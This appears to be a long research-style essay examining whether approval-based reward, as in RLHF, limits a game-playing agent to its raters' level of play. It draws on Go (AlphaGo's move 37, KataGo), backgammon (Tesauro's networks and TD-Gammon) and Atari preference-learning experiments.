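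*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He won the third by 11.5 points. Because he started each game about 18.5 points ahead, he lost about 14 points to KataGo in the second game and 7 in the third. Those are excellent results for a human, but either loss would normally have decided an even game.

The series does show that an engine's win rate may mean little for human players. Morse says that professionals given the same two-stone handicap against FineArt, another leading engine, lose about 90% of their casual games at a minute a move. The engine's estimate of 99% describes what would happen if engines played both sides, and most professionals cannot win from the same lead. A move that KataGo scores as slightly better may therefore be worse for a human who has to play the resulting position.

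Morse also thought that Shin calculated better than KataGo throughout the series, but that KataGo was far better at judging which resulting position was better. Wu makes the same distinction between engines and professionals in general. In his published commentaries, Shin has sometimes called a KataGo recommendation an error and given a move he thinks is correct. A professional who objects to an engine's move may well be right in a sharp fight, but the engine is more likely to be right in a quiet position like the one before move 37.

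### Why the famous cases give no error rate

The famous stories are a biased sample, because a strange engine move seldom becomes famous unless it turns out well or fails spectacularly. Anyone who collected only those stories would conclude that experts are usually wrong about strange engine moves. Suppose experts call 1,000 moves mistakes and are right about 900 of them. If ten of the other 100 become famous and almost all of the 900 are forgotten, the experts' 10% error rate will look close to 100%.

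The result also affects how people describe a move. After AlphaGo won the fifth game, Google could say that the program's doubtful move 48 might have been creative. If Lee had won, people would probably have remembered the same move as the start of a second collapse.

The experts' error rate would also depend on how strong the program was. A program in its first hours of self-play makes thousands of terrible moves, and an amateur who condemned them all would be right nearly every time. The same amateur would often be wrong to condemn a move by the finished AlphaGo. Raters in approval training would have to judge moves from both stages, and their disapproval would become weaker evidence that a move was bad as the program improved.

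A fair estimate would need positions drawn at random, expert verdicts recorded before anyone knew the result, and an exact solution or a very long analysis to check them against. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan came close by using chess endings that have been solved exactly. But they counted the mistakes people made when choosing their own moves, and a player who wouldn't find a good move may still recognise it when someone else plays it.

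## Does approval reward hold an agent near its raters' level?

An agent trained on approval can end up playing better than its raters, because people often recognise good moves that they would not have found. It will still avoid a good move if its raters prefer another. This avoidance is often the only support given for the *ceiling claim*, that approval reward holds an agent at or near its raters' level of play. It isn't enough, because an agent can miss some of the best moves and still beat its raters.

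### Where the claim comes from

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy posted a short essay called *RLHF is just barely RL*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot makers' term for training on approval. Karpathy argued that AlphaGo would not have worked nearly as well with it. In his hypothetical version, people compare two Go positions and choose the one they like better. After perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, a reward model can imitate their "vibe check", and the program learns to play moves that lead to positions the model scores highly.

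Karpathy thought that training a Go program on human approval would clearly not have led anywhere very interesting, for two reasons. First, people's preferences could be misleading, since liking a position is different from winning from it. The second problem, which he considered much worse, was that the program would find positions that the reward model scored highly by mistake. Those mistakes come from the reward model copying the raters' judgement imperfectly, so only his first reason bears on whether the judgement itself limits the agent.

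Karpathy's thought experiment also gives the program very little data. It trains on 100,000 comparisons, while the real AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million positions labelled with the winner, 300 times as many. The program might play badly simply because it had seen too few comparisons.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter written for an MIT Press book, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that relying on prejudgement, where a rater judges an action before seeing its consequences, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". This is because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. They contrast prejudgements with "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the agent acts, such as an exam result or a measured heart rate.

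That reason explains why the agent would miss certain strategies, but not why it would be no stronger than its raters overall, which is what the word "ceiling" suggests. The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, though Silver and Sutton don't describe any. Later in the chapter they drop the qualification and write that in human-centred training "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

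"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a good argument that errors an agent inherits from experts can last. It suggests that an agent trained on expert answers a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and one trained 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People got past those ideas by testing them against the world. Similarly, a Go program trained on professionals' approval in 2015 would probably have learned that an early 3-3 invasion was bad.

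In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a form of approval training as a safety measure. An overseer rates each step by how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to, and the agent learns only to maximise the rating of its next step. The agent then has no incentive to learn long plans that the overseer doesn't understand. They accept that this also rules out some excellent plans, and write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach this way. Yet they also think that such an agent could become superhuman, and could do better than one that imitates people.

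### What follows from the premises

Written out in steps, the argument for a ceiling is this:

1. Raters judge a move before they know how the game will end.
2. The agent learns to play the move that it predicts they will rate highest.
3. In some positions, raters prefer another move to the best one.
4. Therefore the agent does not play the best move in those positions.
5. Therefore the agent stays at or near the raters' level of play.

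Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 if the reward model predicts the ratings correctly and the agent picks the top-rated move. Step 1 helps explain why step 3 is likely to be true, but step 4 follows without it.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps, because it compares the agent with the raters as players and none of those steps is about how well the raters play. The missing premise is that the raters' top-rated moves are, on average, about as good as the moves they play. If raters usually play worse than they judge, an agent that always plays their top-rated move will beat them.

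An invented position with four moves shows how this can happen. Each move has a chance of winning against a fixed opponent and an approval score from 0 to 1.

| Move | Chance of winning | Approval | How often the rater plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a solid move | 52% | 0.80 | 60% |
| B, a reasonable alternative | 50% | 0.70 | 30% |
| C, an unorthodox move | 56% | 0.20 | Never |
| D, a blunder | 30% | 0.05 | 10% |

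The agent always plays A and wins 52% of the time. The rater's average is 0.6 × 52 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 30, or 49.2%. The agent therefore beats its rater by 2.8 percentage points, though its win rate would be 4 points higher if it played the best move.

Avoiding move D accounts for 2.2 points of the agent's 2.8-point advantage, and playing A instead of B accounts for the other 0.6. The rater knows that D is bad but plays it one time in ten, perhaps because he is short of time or has overlooked the opponent's reply. A rater who always played A would be as strong as the agent in this position.

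Suppose instead that D is a flashy sacrifice that doesn't work, and the rater gives it 0.85 because he admires it but is usually too cautious to play it. The agent plays D every time and wins 30%, far less than the rater does. Approval reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will even reach its raters' level. It may do worse wherever the raters give the wrong move the highest rating but don't usually play it themselves.

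### Moves that nobody gets to rate

In the standard recipe, raters see only what the agent does, so they can't approve of an unusual move until the agent plays it. Suppose the agent starts out by imitating people and gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, the figure that Google announced for move 37. If the agent samples 100 moves from that position, the chance that this move comes up at least once is about 1%. The agent would need about 23,000 samples to raise that chance to 90%.

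A program rewarded for winning has the same difficulty, and it also needs many games to learn what an accurate rater could tell it with one rating. Suppose C wins 56% of games and A wins 52%, and the program has to learn this from results alone. It needs about 1,250 games with each move before that gap is twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation. If it plays C once in 10,000 visits to the position, collecting those games takes 12.5 million visits. In practice, it needs fewer visits to this position because neural networks also learn from similar ones.

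The two kinds of reward differ most in their effect after the agent tries C. With win reward, games that include C will on average make the agent more likely to play it again. With approval reward, the 0.20 makes the agent even less likely to try C or similar moves. Showing raters unusual moves more often would solve the problem of rarity, but it wouldn't help with a move that they see and still dislike.

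### How much can wrong ratings cost?

The damage from wrong ratings has a mathematical limit, at least against a fixed opponent. Let *q* be the true chance of winning after a move if the agent plays perfectly from then on, and *r* the rater's estimate of it. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than *e*. If *a* is the move with the highest rating and *b* is the best move, then

q(a) ≥ r(a) − e ≥ r(b) − e ≥ q(b) − 2e

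The first and last steps hold because no rating is off by more than *e*, and the middle step holds because *a* has the top rating. The agent's move is therefore at most 2*e* worse than the best one. In the worst case, the rater overrates the agent's move and underrates the best move, each by *e*.

The table gives approval scores, such as 0.20 for C, rather than estimated winning chances, so they can't go straight into this formula. But the agent's choice depends only on the order of the ratings. The rater could have put C third while thinking that A, B and C all win about 53% of the time, if he slightly preferred A to B and B to C. His largest error would then be just over 3 points, which makes the limit just over 6, and the actual loss is 4. So a low approval score doesn't necessarily mean the rater badly misjudged the move. Conversely, a rater who overestimates every move by 20 points does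 no harm, because the order stays the same.

These losses can add up over a whole game. AlphaGo chose 106 moves in the game with move 37. If each move can lose 2e, the total can reach 212e, so a program trained on ratings accurate to within one percentage point could in theory lose 212 points. This limit guarantees nothing, since nobody can lose more than 100 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points over the game, the ratings would have to be accurate to within about 0.05 of a point, and no professional can judge a Go position that finely.

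Singh and Yee published the general form of this result in 1994. It uses a discount γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and it puts the total loss at no more than

2γe / (1 − γ)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves the formula and gives an example, corresponding to γ = 0.99, in which a 1% error in the estimated values can cause a loss of up to 198%. The survey calls the bound pessimistic but finite. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gets the same total by adding up the loss one decision at a time.

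*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) constructs a problem in which losses do build up at about this worst-case rate. The estimated values are all nearly right, but the small errors put the actions in the wrong order, so the agent keeps choosing badly. Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in a small grid world where an agent has to push a block into a hole. With accurate ratings, the agent could solve the task by considering only the next rating. When they added random errors to the ratings, it had to consider more steps at once.

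Raters' errors would probably do less harm in Go than in these worst cases. Many positions have several moves that are about equally good, so preferring the wrong one barely affects the program's chance of winning. Move 37 seems to have been played in such a position, judging by KataGo's analysis. Recurring errors, such as those that come from rules every rater has learned, would do more damage.

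These formulas don't include the rater's own playing strength. A rater who played terribly but judged every move perfectly could still train a perfect player. If approval reward imposes a ceiling, that ceiling depends on how accurately the raters judge moves, and their playing rank is only a rough guide to that accuracy.

### Why an agent can improve on a rater who knows his own chances

No one can be expected to rate moves perfectly by how they would fare under perfect play. But the agent is still guaranteed to play at least as well as the rater if each rating is the rater's own chance of winning were he to take over after that move. These ratings describe his own play, including his later mistakes.

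The agent then always takes the top-rated move. By the policy improvement theorem, its result can't be worse than the rater's. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter in the standard textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, proves this roughly as follows. Suppose the agent chooses one move and the rater plays the rest of the game. The rater's normal chance of winning is an average over the moves he might play, and the highest rating is at least as high as that average, so letting the agent choose can't lower the chance of winning. The same reasoning applies if the agent also chooses the next move before handing over to the rater, and so on until the agent is choosing every move.

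A single round of this can improve play a great deal. One of the textbook's examples is a four-by-four grid with exits in two opposite corners. Someone who wanders at random needs between 14 and 22 steps on average to get out, depending on where he starts. Suppose each square is labelled with the random wanderer's average number of steps from there, and a second player always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. The second player gets out by a shortest route from any square, in at most three steps. The "rater" here moves at random, but accurate ratings of his play are enough to teach perfect play.

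*Dynamic Programming* notes that in general the theorem guarantees only an improvement. To improve again, someone has to work out how well the new player does, because the old ratings assume that the old player finishes each game. In another of the textbook's examples, a car rental firm decides each night how many cars to move between two branches. Getting from never moving any cars to the best possible plan takes four rounds, and the computer recalculates the values for the latest plan before each new round.

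AlphaZero got such fresh values from its self-play games. A rater can't supply them if he keeps estimating his own chances of winning. The agent then improves only one step beyond his level, because his ratings still assume that he will finish the game. He could try to estimate the *agent's* chances instead, but he would have to predict the results of a player already stronger than he is. If raters give fresh ratings throughout training, as they did for Christiano and colleagues, they see what the agent now plays but not how well it would handle the positions that follow.

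This also means a rater could reject move C without being wrong about anything. Suppose C wins 56% of games if a strong engine follows it up, but only 45% if the rater does, because he would soon misplay the complications. If someone asks him how well he would do after C, 45% is the right answer. The agent then prefers A, at 52%, and never learns that it could have handled C. This is especially likely with sacrifices, which work only if the player knows what to do next.

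Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning from an expert's values. An agent that always takes the move these values favour does at least as well as the expert, but may still fall far short of the best possible play. Looking several moves ahead before using the values reduces the possible shortfall. With a discount of 0.99, their formulas imply that looking ten moves ahead makes the possible shortfall roughly ten times smaller.

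The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a real Go program because it assumes exact ratings, and no professional knows the exact chance of winning after each of 250 legal moves. If the estimates are off by up to *e*, the agent can fall short of the guarantee by up to 2*e* per move, which may cancel the improvement. The theorem also assumes that the opponent doesn't change. In self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, so a move that works against the current version may fail against a later one.

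### Are Go players better at judging moves than at playing them?

How far an approval-trained agent could outplay its raters depends largely on how much better people judge moves than play them. Karpathy calls this the generator–discriminator gap. He gives the example of a poem about paperclips, which most people would struggle to write well, though they can pick the best of several. The gap is his favourite reason why approval training helps chatbots. But he doesn't consider it when he discusses Go, where it would count against his prediction.

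Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains the gap by tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but can't put into words. Someone with a wrong theory of what makes a good answer may still recognise one whenever he sees it. He has to rely on his theory to produce an answer, while a computer that has learned to predict his judgements can search for the answer he would like best. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria.

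Go offers some evidence that experts can recognise good moves they would not have found themselves. By Fan Hui's account, experts had not imagined AlphaGo's move 40 in the fifth game but accepted it on sight. Tactical moves are probably the easiest to recognise. A player may overlook the one move that saves a group of stones, but once someone points it out, he can often read through the replies and confirm that it works.

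Players also make mistakes they would never approve of, because they get tired, run short of time, or forget to check a reply. Walter Browne knew that his queen should beat the rook, yet at first he failed to win. An agent that learned from the raters' calm judgement would avoid many of their lapses, as it avoids move D in the example.

The gap between how well a player judges moves and how well he plays is probably smaller for quiet moves. A player can't check a shoulder hit the way he checks a capture. He has to imagine how the game might continue and decide who would be better off, which is also how he chooses his own moves. If he could judge positions much better than he plays, he could improve his play by looking at the position after each legal move and choosing the move whose result he liked best.

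Lack of time is part of what stops him. At four seconds for each of 250 moves, he would need about 17 minutes per turn, or about 30 hours for the 106 moves that AlphaGo made in its second game. Lee had two hours and then overtime. The reward model can rate all the moves in an instant, so an agent trained on single-move ratings would play roughly as its rater might if he had the time and patience to look briefly at every legal move. That could make it noticeably stronger than the rater is over the board, but not as strong as AlphaGo, because a quick look at every move adds nothing to what the rater understands.

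Extra time also does little to correct errors that players have learned. A professional who believes an early 3-3 invasion helps the opponent will think so whether he is choosing a move or rating someone else's. Seeing the move doesn't help him, since he already knew about it and had rejected it.

### People as opponents instead of judges

People could also have taught AlphaGo by playing against it. Suppose DeepMind had hired thousands of players, from beginners to professionals, and rewarded the program only for beating them. The players' opinions of its moves would not have affected the reward. If the program had won 56% of the games in which it played C, it would have learned to play C, even if every opponent had thought it was a bad move.

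A judge can steer the program towards solid play by rating solid moves highly. An opponent could do so only by losing on purpose whenever the program played solidly, and even that would teach the program nothing if it was already certain to win.

Silver and Sutton allow people to fill this second role. They count a human's reaction as a grounded reward if it reports a consequence, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it tasted good. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good supplies only a prejudgement. In Go, a professional's loss to the program is grounded information, but his rating of one of its moves halfway through the game is a prejudgement.

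Training against human opponents would also have limited the program. It would have learned to exploit their particular weaknesses, perhaps with tricks that a stronger player would refute. Once it was winning 99% of its games, it would have had few defeats to learn from, whereas in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the program. People also play far too slowly to supply anything like the 44 million games from which AlphaZero learned chess.

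## What happened when a backgammon program was trained on an expert's ratings?

The closest anyone has come to testing an approval-trained AlphaGo was in backgammon, starting in 1987. Over the next few years Gerald Tesauro, a researcher and strong backgammon player, trained networks on his own ratings of moves, then on the moves he chose in his own games, and finally on the results of games a network played against itself. The networks that learned from results became the strongest, but they also had far more data, and the later ones looked ahead.

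In backgammon, each player rolls two dice to move 15 checkers along a track of 24 points, in the opposite direction to the opponent. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is a *blot*, and an opponent who lands on it hits it and sends it back to the far end of the board. Putting two or more checkers on a point, called *making the point*, stops the opponent from landing there. Winning before the opponent has taken off any checkers is a *gammon*, which counts double.

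Searching ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation because of the dice. There are 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so looking even one turn ahead means considering several hundred continuations. Tesauro's early programs just scored each legal move and played the one with the highest score.

### Ratings from −100 to +100

In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll. Tesauro scored some of the legal moves in each position, from −100 for the worst possible move to +100 for the best. The network learned to predict these scores, so it was in effect a reward model, and the program played the move to which the network gave the highest predicted score.

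Tesauro could not score every move, and leaving out the unscored ones would have kept whole types of move out of the training. The procedure skipped an unscored move 75% of the time (92% after a roll of doubles) and otherwise gave it a random score between −65 and +35. These scores averaged −15, on the guess that an unscored move was probably bad. The guess was sensible, but a strong move that Tesauro had overlooked would also get a negative score on average.

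The best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. A similar network trained without the random scores won 45%. One given only the raw board, without extra inputs such as the risk of being hit, won 41%. Human knowledge therefore came from the extra inputs as well as the ratings.

Tesauro then played 20 games against one of the networks and lost 11–9. When he and Sejnowski went through the games, they concluded that the network had been extremely lucky. It had played 11 games without a serious mistake and won six of them, which seemed about right. In each of the other nine it had made at least one blunder as bad as carelessly losing a piece in chess, yet it had won five. They thought it was more likely to have won one or two of those nine, for a total of seven or eight out of 20. They therefore estimated that it would win about 35 to 40% of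 its games against experts. A player with that win rate would win 11 or more games out of 20 between 5% and 13% of the time.

So the network probably played worse than its rater. This fits the ceiling claim, but Tesauro himself recognised the blunders as bad moves, so the network made them because it had failed to learn his judgement accurately. On 1,000 test positions, the best network picked the move he preferred only 54% of the time. It was too weak for errors in his own judgement to matter much.

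More ratings might have helped, though the evidence is weak. A network trained on half the positions did about as well against Gammontool as one trained on all of them, but each score was uncertain by five percentage points. Tesauro and Sejnowski thought that extra hand-made examples would fix many of the blunders, but that subtler ideas such as timing might take an unmanageable number of examples or a different kind of training.

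### Learning from the expert's own moves

Tesauro soon stopped using numerical ratings. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* explains that scoring every alternative takes too long and that experts don't think in absolute scores. Tesauro instead recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained networks to prefer the position after his move to the position after any other legal move. To keep the preferences consistent, each network gave every position a single number and compared the two numbers, much as the reward models of Christiano and colleagues did almost thirty years later.

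The new networks won 64% of their games against Gammontool, up from 59% with the old method, and 42% against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35%. The gain against Gammontool is about twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation, but the gain against Tesauro could easily be luck, because the older networks were so slow that he had played them only 100 times. He also noticed that the new networks blundered less often and that he could understand the blunders they did make.

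This method produced Neurogammon, which won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London (Tesauro, 1989, *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*). Neurogammon learned by imitation, like the first stage of AlphaGo, so its success is not evidence about training a program with expert approval as the reward. The recorded choices showed which move Tesauro preferred, but not how bad he thought the others were.

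### Learning from results

For his next program, TD-Gammon, Tesauro removed the teacher. The network estimated the result of a position, chose the moves for both sides, and adjusted itself as the game went on. The rule, from Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here *w* is the network's set of adjustable numbers, and Y(t) is its estimate at position *t*. The term ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change *w* to raise the estimate for position *k*. The constant α sets the size of each step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions.

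Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning, then 60% after the next move. The rise suggests that 50% was too low, so the rule raises the estimate for the earlier position. With λ at 0.7, the value Tesauro used in his first experiments, it also raises the estimates for the two positions before that, at 0.7 and 0.49 of the strength. After the last position, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The other corrections use only the network's own estimates, so the only outside information it receives is the reward for winning finished games, with gammons counted separately.

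At first the network played at random, and its games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Tesauro did not expect much from the experiment.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) contains the best-controlled comparison. Tesauro gave two sets of networks the same description of the raw board, without hand-made inputs. One set learned from self-play, and the other from his preferred moves in more than 15,000 positions. None of the networks looked ahead. After 200,000 training games, the best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, while the best network trained on his choices won 59.4%. The self-play network also won 55% of 10,000 games between the two, a lead far too large to be due to chance. Over another 10,000 games, the self-play network tied with Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had hand-made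 inputs.

On a separate set of 500 positions, the self-play networks chose the same move as Tesauro somewhat less often than the networks trained on his choices did, even though the self-play networks were the stronger players. Ranking the networks by how often they matched the expert would therefore have put the weaker ones first.

The network trained on Tesauro's choices tended to build blockades, as he did, which led to complicated positions that it then misplayed. The self-play network tended to run and attack, and it had learned to handle the positions that this style produced.

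Self-play had no such advantage in simple endings. When both players are only taking checkers off, a table can give the exact chance of winning, so Tesauro could check moves against it. The self-play networks caught up with those trained on his choices only once they were large enough. He rarely went wrong in these positions, so his choices were good training examples.

Adding Neurogammon's hand-made inputs improved the self-play networks further. In the conference version of the same paper, Tesauro describes a network with twice as many internal units that trained for over a month on more than 300,000 games. It won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. In October 1991 it played the former world champion Bill Robertie for most of a day and lost 18 games to 13. A catalogue entry for Robertie (1993), in *Learning from the Machine*, quotes him as saying that the program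 "has no human knowledge built into it". That was true of the earlier networks, but this one used Neurogammon's hand-made inputs.

Versions of this program then played a series of matches against leading players. Points include gammons and any doubling of the stakes.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Result for TD-Gammon | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | Lost by 13 points | −0.25 |
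| 2.0, 1992 | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | Lost by 7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | Lost by 1 point | −0.03 |

Forty games are too few to measure small differences, because two equal players would often finish three wins above or below an even score. Robertie also studied version 2.1's play and thought it was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the world's best players. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) ranks the program, with a little look-ahead, above the best human players.

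### The slot and the split

TD-Gammon's success led experts to reconsider some of their own moves. A player who opens with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 has to decide how to play the 1. For about thirty years nearly all experts *slotted*, moving one checker from their 6-point to their 5-point, where it stood alone. The opponent can hit it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and a hit sets the player back 20 steps. If the opponent misses, the player can usually bring up a second checker and make the 5-point, one of the most valuable on the board. The alternative is to *split* the two checkers at the far end by moving one a single step, which risks little.

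Experts compared the two plays with rollouts, which are thousands of games played with different dice, and preferred the play with the higher average result, or *equity*. In 1992 Robertie published rollouts by TD-Gammon in which the split had the higher equity. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. Tesauro writes that by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

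TD-Gammon's rollouts relied on its own play, though, so if it handled the positions after a split better than those after a slot, they would have favoured the split even if the slot was better for other players. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, repeated the test with GNU Backgammon, a later program that did best in a 2007 contest between several programs. With a 2-1, the slot scored +0.0088 points per game and the split +0.0045, and most experts had by then gone back to the slot. With a 4-1, the split still led by 0.0087, but its lead had been shrinking as programs improved.

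A second program, eXtreme Gammon, also puts the slot ahead for a 2-1. Its *Opening at 4 away* gives a margin of 0.0087 for a player leading 7–6 in a match to 11. But the best play also depends on the score. For a player trailing 10–7 in a match of the same length, the program puts the split ahead by 0.034.

So the experts of the 1980s were probably right, or close enough, about how to play the 2-1, and they changed a play that was fine because of TD-Gammon. The size of the rollouts may have been part of the problem. At the gammon rates in Keith's results, a plain rollout needs more than 800,000 games of each play before a gap of 0.0043 is twice a typical chance fluctuation. Tesauro describes rollouts of several thousand games. Programs can cancel out some of the luck and so need fewer games, but a gap this small is still hard to detect.

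An agent trained on expert approval in 1990 would also have learned to slot with a 4-1, but this would hardly have affected its results. A player moves first with a 4-1 in about one game in 30, so the agent would lose about three points in 10,000 games from the error.

### The 4-4 roll of 1988

In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four steps each. He used two of them to hit a blot and make his 4-point, and the other two to move a pair of checkers from his 11-point to his 7-point, which strengthened his blockade. Three world-class commentators, Kent Goulding, Robertie and Nack Ballard, approved of the play. Tesauro comments that it is hard to imagine a good human player doing anything else.

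TD-Gammon also hit and made the 4-point, but it used the other half of the roll to advance its two rear checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point. This went against traditional theory, which held that the 21-point was the safer base in enemy territory and that the 7-point was a better place for a block than the 11-point. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, and Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the result. Some concluded that they had generally undervalued the 17-point.

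A gap that size is more than twenty times the one between the slot and the split with a 2-1, and about 1,500 games of each play would be enough to detect it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A mistake that TD-Gammon repeated in every game is harder to rule out, because Tesauro's evidence is the program's own rollout, with no independent check like the one later programs gave the opening rolls. According to the GNU Backgammon manual, though, when a program rolls out two plays from the same position, its errors tend to affect both in the same way, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone.

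If TD-Gammon was right, this is backgammon's best example of a good move that approval training would probably have missed. The commentators were not asked to compare the two plays, and might have changed their minds if they had been. But strong players generally shared the rule against TD-Gammon's choice, so more raters would not have helped much. The error would also have mattered far more than misjudging the slot, since a program that undervalues the 17-point will misplay many other positions.

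### How much was due to the reward?

The two programs in the 1992 comparison had the same inputs and type of network, and neither used search, but they were trained on different amounts of data. At 50 to 60 positions a game, 200,000 games contain about 11 million positions, some 700 times as many as the expert's 15,000. At ten seconds each, Tesauro would have needed about three and a half years of nonstop work to rate them. The extra data is partly an advantage of rewarding wins, because producing game results takes only computer time. Still, the comparison doesn't show what a program would have learned from 11 million accurate human judgements.

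The later versions of TD-Gammon are even harder to compare with the 1987 network, because they were larger, trained for longer and, from version 2.0, looked ahead. They were nearly evenly matched with Robertie, which shows how strong a program can become by learning from results with the help of hand-made inputs and some search, but not how much each of these contributed.

Backgammon also suits self-play unusually well. The dice push a program into positions it would never choose, so it keeps learning how they play out. Without dice, a program can settle into a narrow style that works only against itself, and Tesauro cites cases of this in checkers and Go.

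Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the game itself helps learning by replacing TD-Gammon's learning rule with a much cruder one. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, made a slightly altered copy, and had the two play a few games with the same dice. If the copy won clearly, they moved the original 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best networks reached about 45%. The method never used an expert's opinion, so results alone can teach a good deal even with a poor learning rule, although the expert-trained program still won most of the games.

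The network trained on Tesauro's choices in 1992 was also limited by learning from a fixed set of positions, which had little to do with how good his judgement was. He and Sejnowski had written extra examples by hand to correct the worst errors of their early networks, but this one received no new ratings when it built a blockade and then misplayed it. In standard approval training, the raters keep judging the agent's latest play. Tesauro would have seen those blunders and marked them down, and the network might have come much closer to his own level, or passed it.

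## How did other programs trained on human judgement play?

In the Atari experiments of 2017 and 2018, people kept rating an agent's own play while it learned, which Tesauro never did with his 1992 network. In one experiment, most of the agents outscored the people who had trained them. The chess and Go programs learned from written comments, recorded moves, or an engine's ratings, so they are less direct evidence about approval from human experts.

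### Atari agents that people rated

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, had nine people teach a program the Atari version of ten-pin bowling. The player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. A perfect score is 270. Each trainer first played two full games, so that the researchers could gauge the trainer's own skill, and then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. For the next 15 minutes, the trainer watched a fresh agent play and signalled how good or bad its behaviour was, roughly 1,000 times in all.

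The agent's network learned from these ratings to predict the rating each of the four possible actions would get in the current picture, and the agent always took the action with the highest prediction. It did not plan ahead, and the game's score was not part of its reward.

The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and after 15 minutes it passed the score of a professional games tester from an earlier Atari study. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainers, and the other three at least roughly matched theirs. The count of six is weak evidence by itself, because nine coin tosses give six or more heads about a quarter of the time, and two games only roughly measure how well someone bowls. But the agents did far better than programs that learned from the score, which reached only 35 to 70 points after days of training. A program scores only when the ball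 hits the pins, so one that starts by acting at random has little to learn from.

The result is evidence against the idea that approval reward has a ceiling, but barely counts against Silver and Sutton's version, which concerns judgements made before the outcome is known. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. A trainer who signals approval after a strike is mostly reporting the outcome. Because of the delay, the program applied each rating to everything the agent had done in the previous four seconds or so. Eight trainers used a version that gave most of the credit to the last second, and their agents did worse.

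Bowling is also unusually easy to judge compared with how hard it is to play. Anyone can count fallen pins, but it takes practice to release the ball from the right spot and spin it at the right moment. The best earlier program for the game had learned from recordings of people playing, and it scored lower than the agents in this experiment. Warnell and colleagues suggest that ratings work better than demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise. A professional judging a shoulder hit in Go has no immediate score to rely on.

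In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the raters saw less of what an action led to. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons between 1.7-second clips for each of seven games. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not simply learn to read it.

The contractors needed little expertise. They played each game for five minutes and then followed a written guide. In the guide for Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and losing the player's own ship was very bad. The contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got into its situation, so their job was close to keeping score. Nobody could write such a guide for Go, because a second of play seldom contains an event that is plainly good or bad.

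On most of the games, the agents trained by people did about as well as agents trained on the same number of comparisons from a program using the true score, or slightly worse. But in Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by people outscored one that had learned from the real score with a similar algorithm. Random driving seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives little guidance at first, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

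Each human-trained result came from a single run, so luck may explain some of these differences. Christiano and colleagues compared their agents with score-trained agents, not with the contractors, so we can't tell from their results whether approval kept the agents near their raters' level. Enduro shows that people's judgement can lead an agent to good play that it would be slow to discover from results. The worry with move 37 is that people's judgement would instead lead the agent away from it.

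In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike, Pohlen and colleagues (2018) combined human comparisons with recordings of human play, so their experiment tested both approval and imitation. Their agents beat a program trained only by imitation in seven games and were strictly superhuman in two games. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They also helped in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

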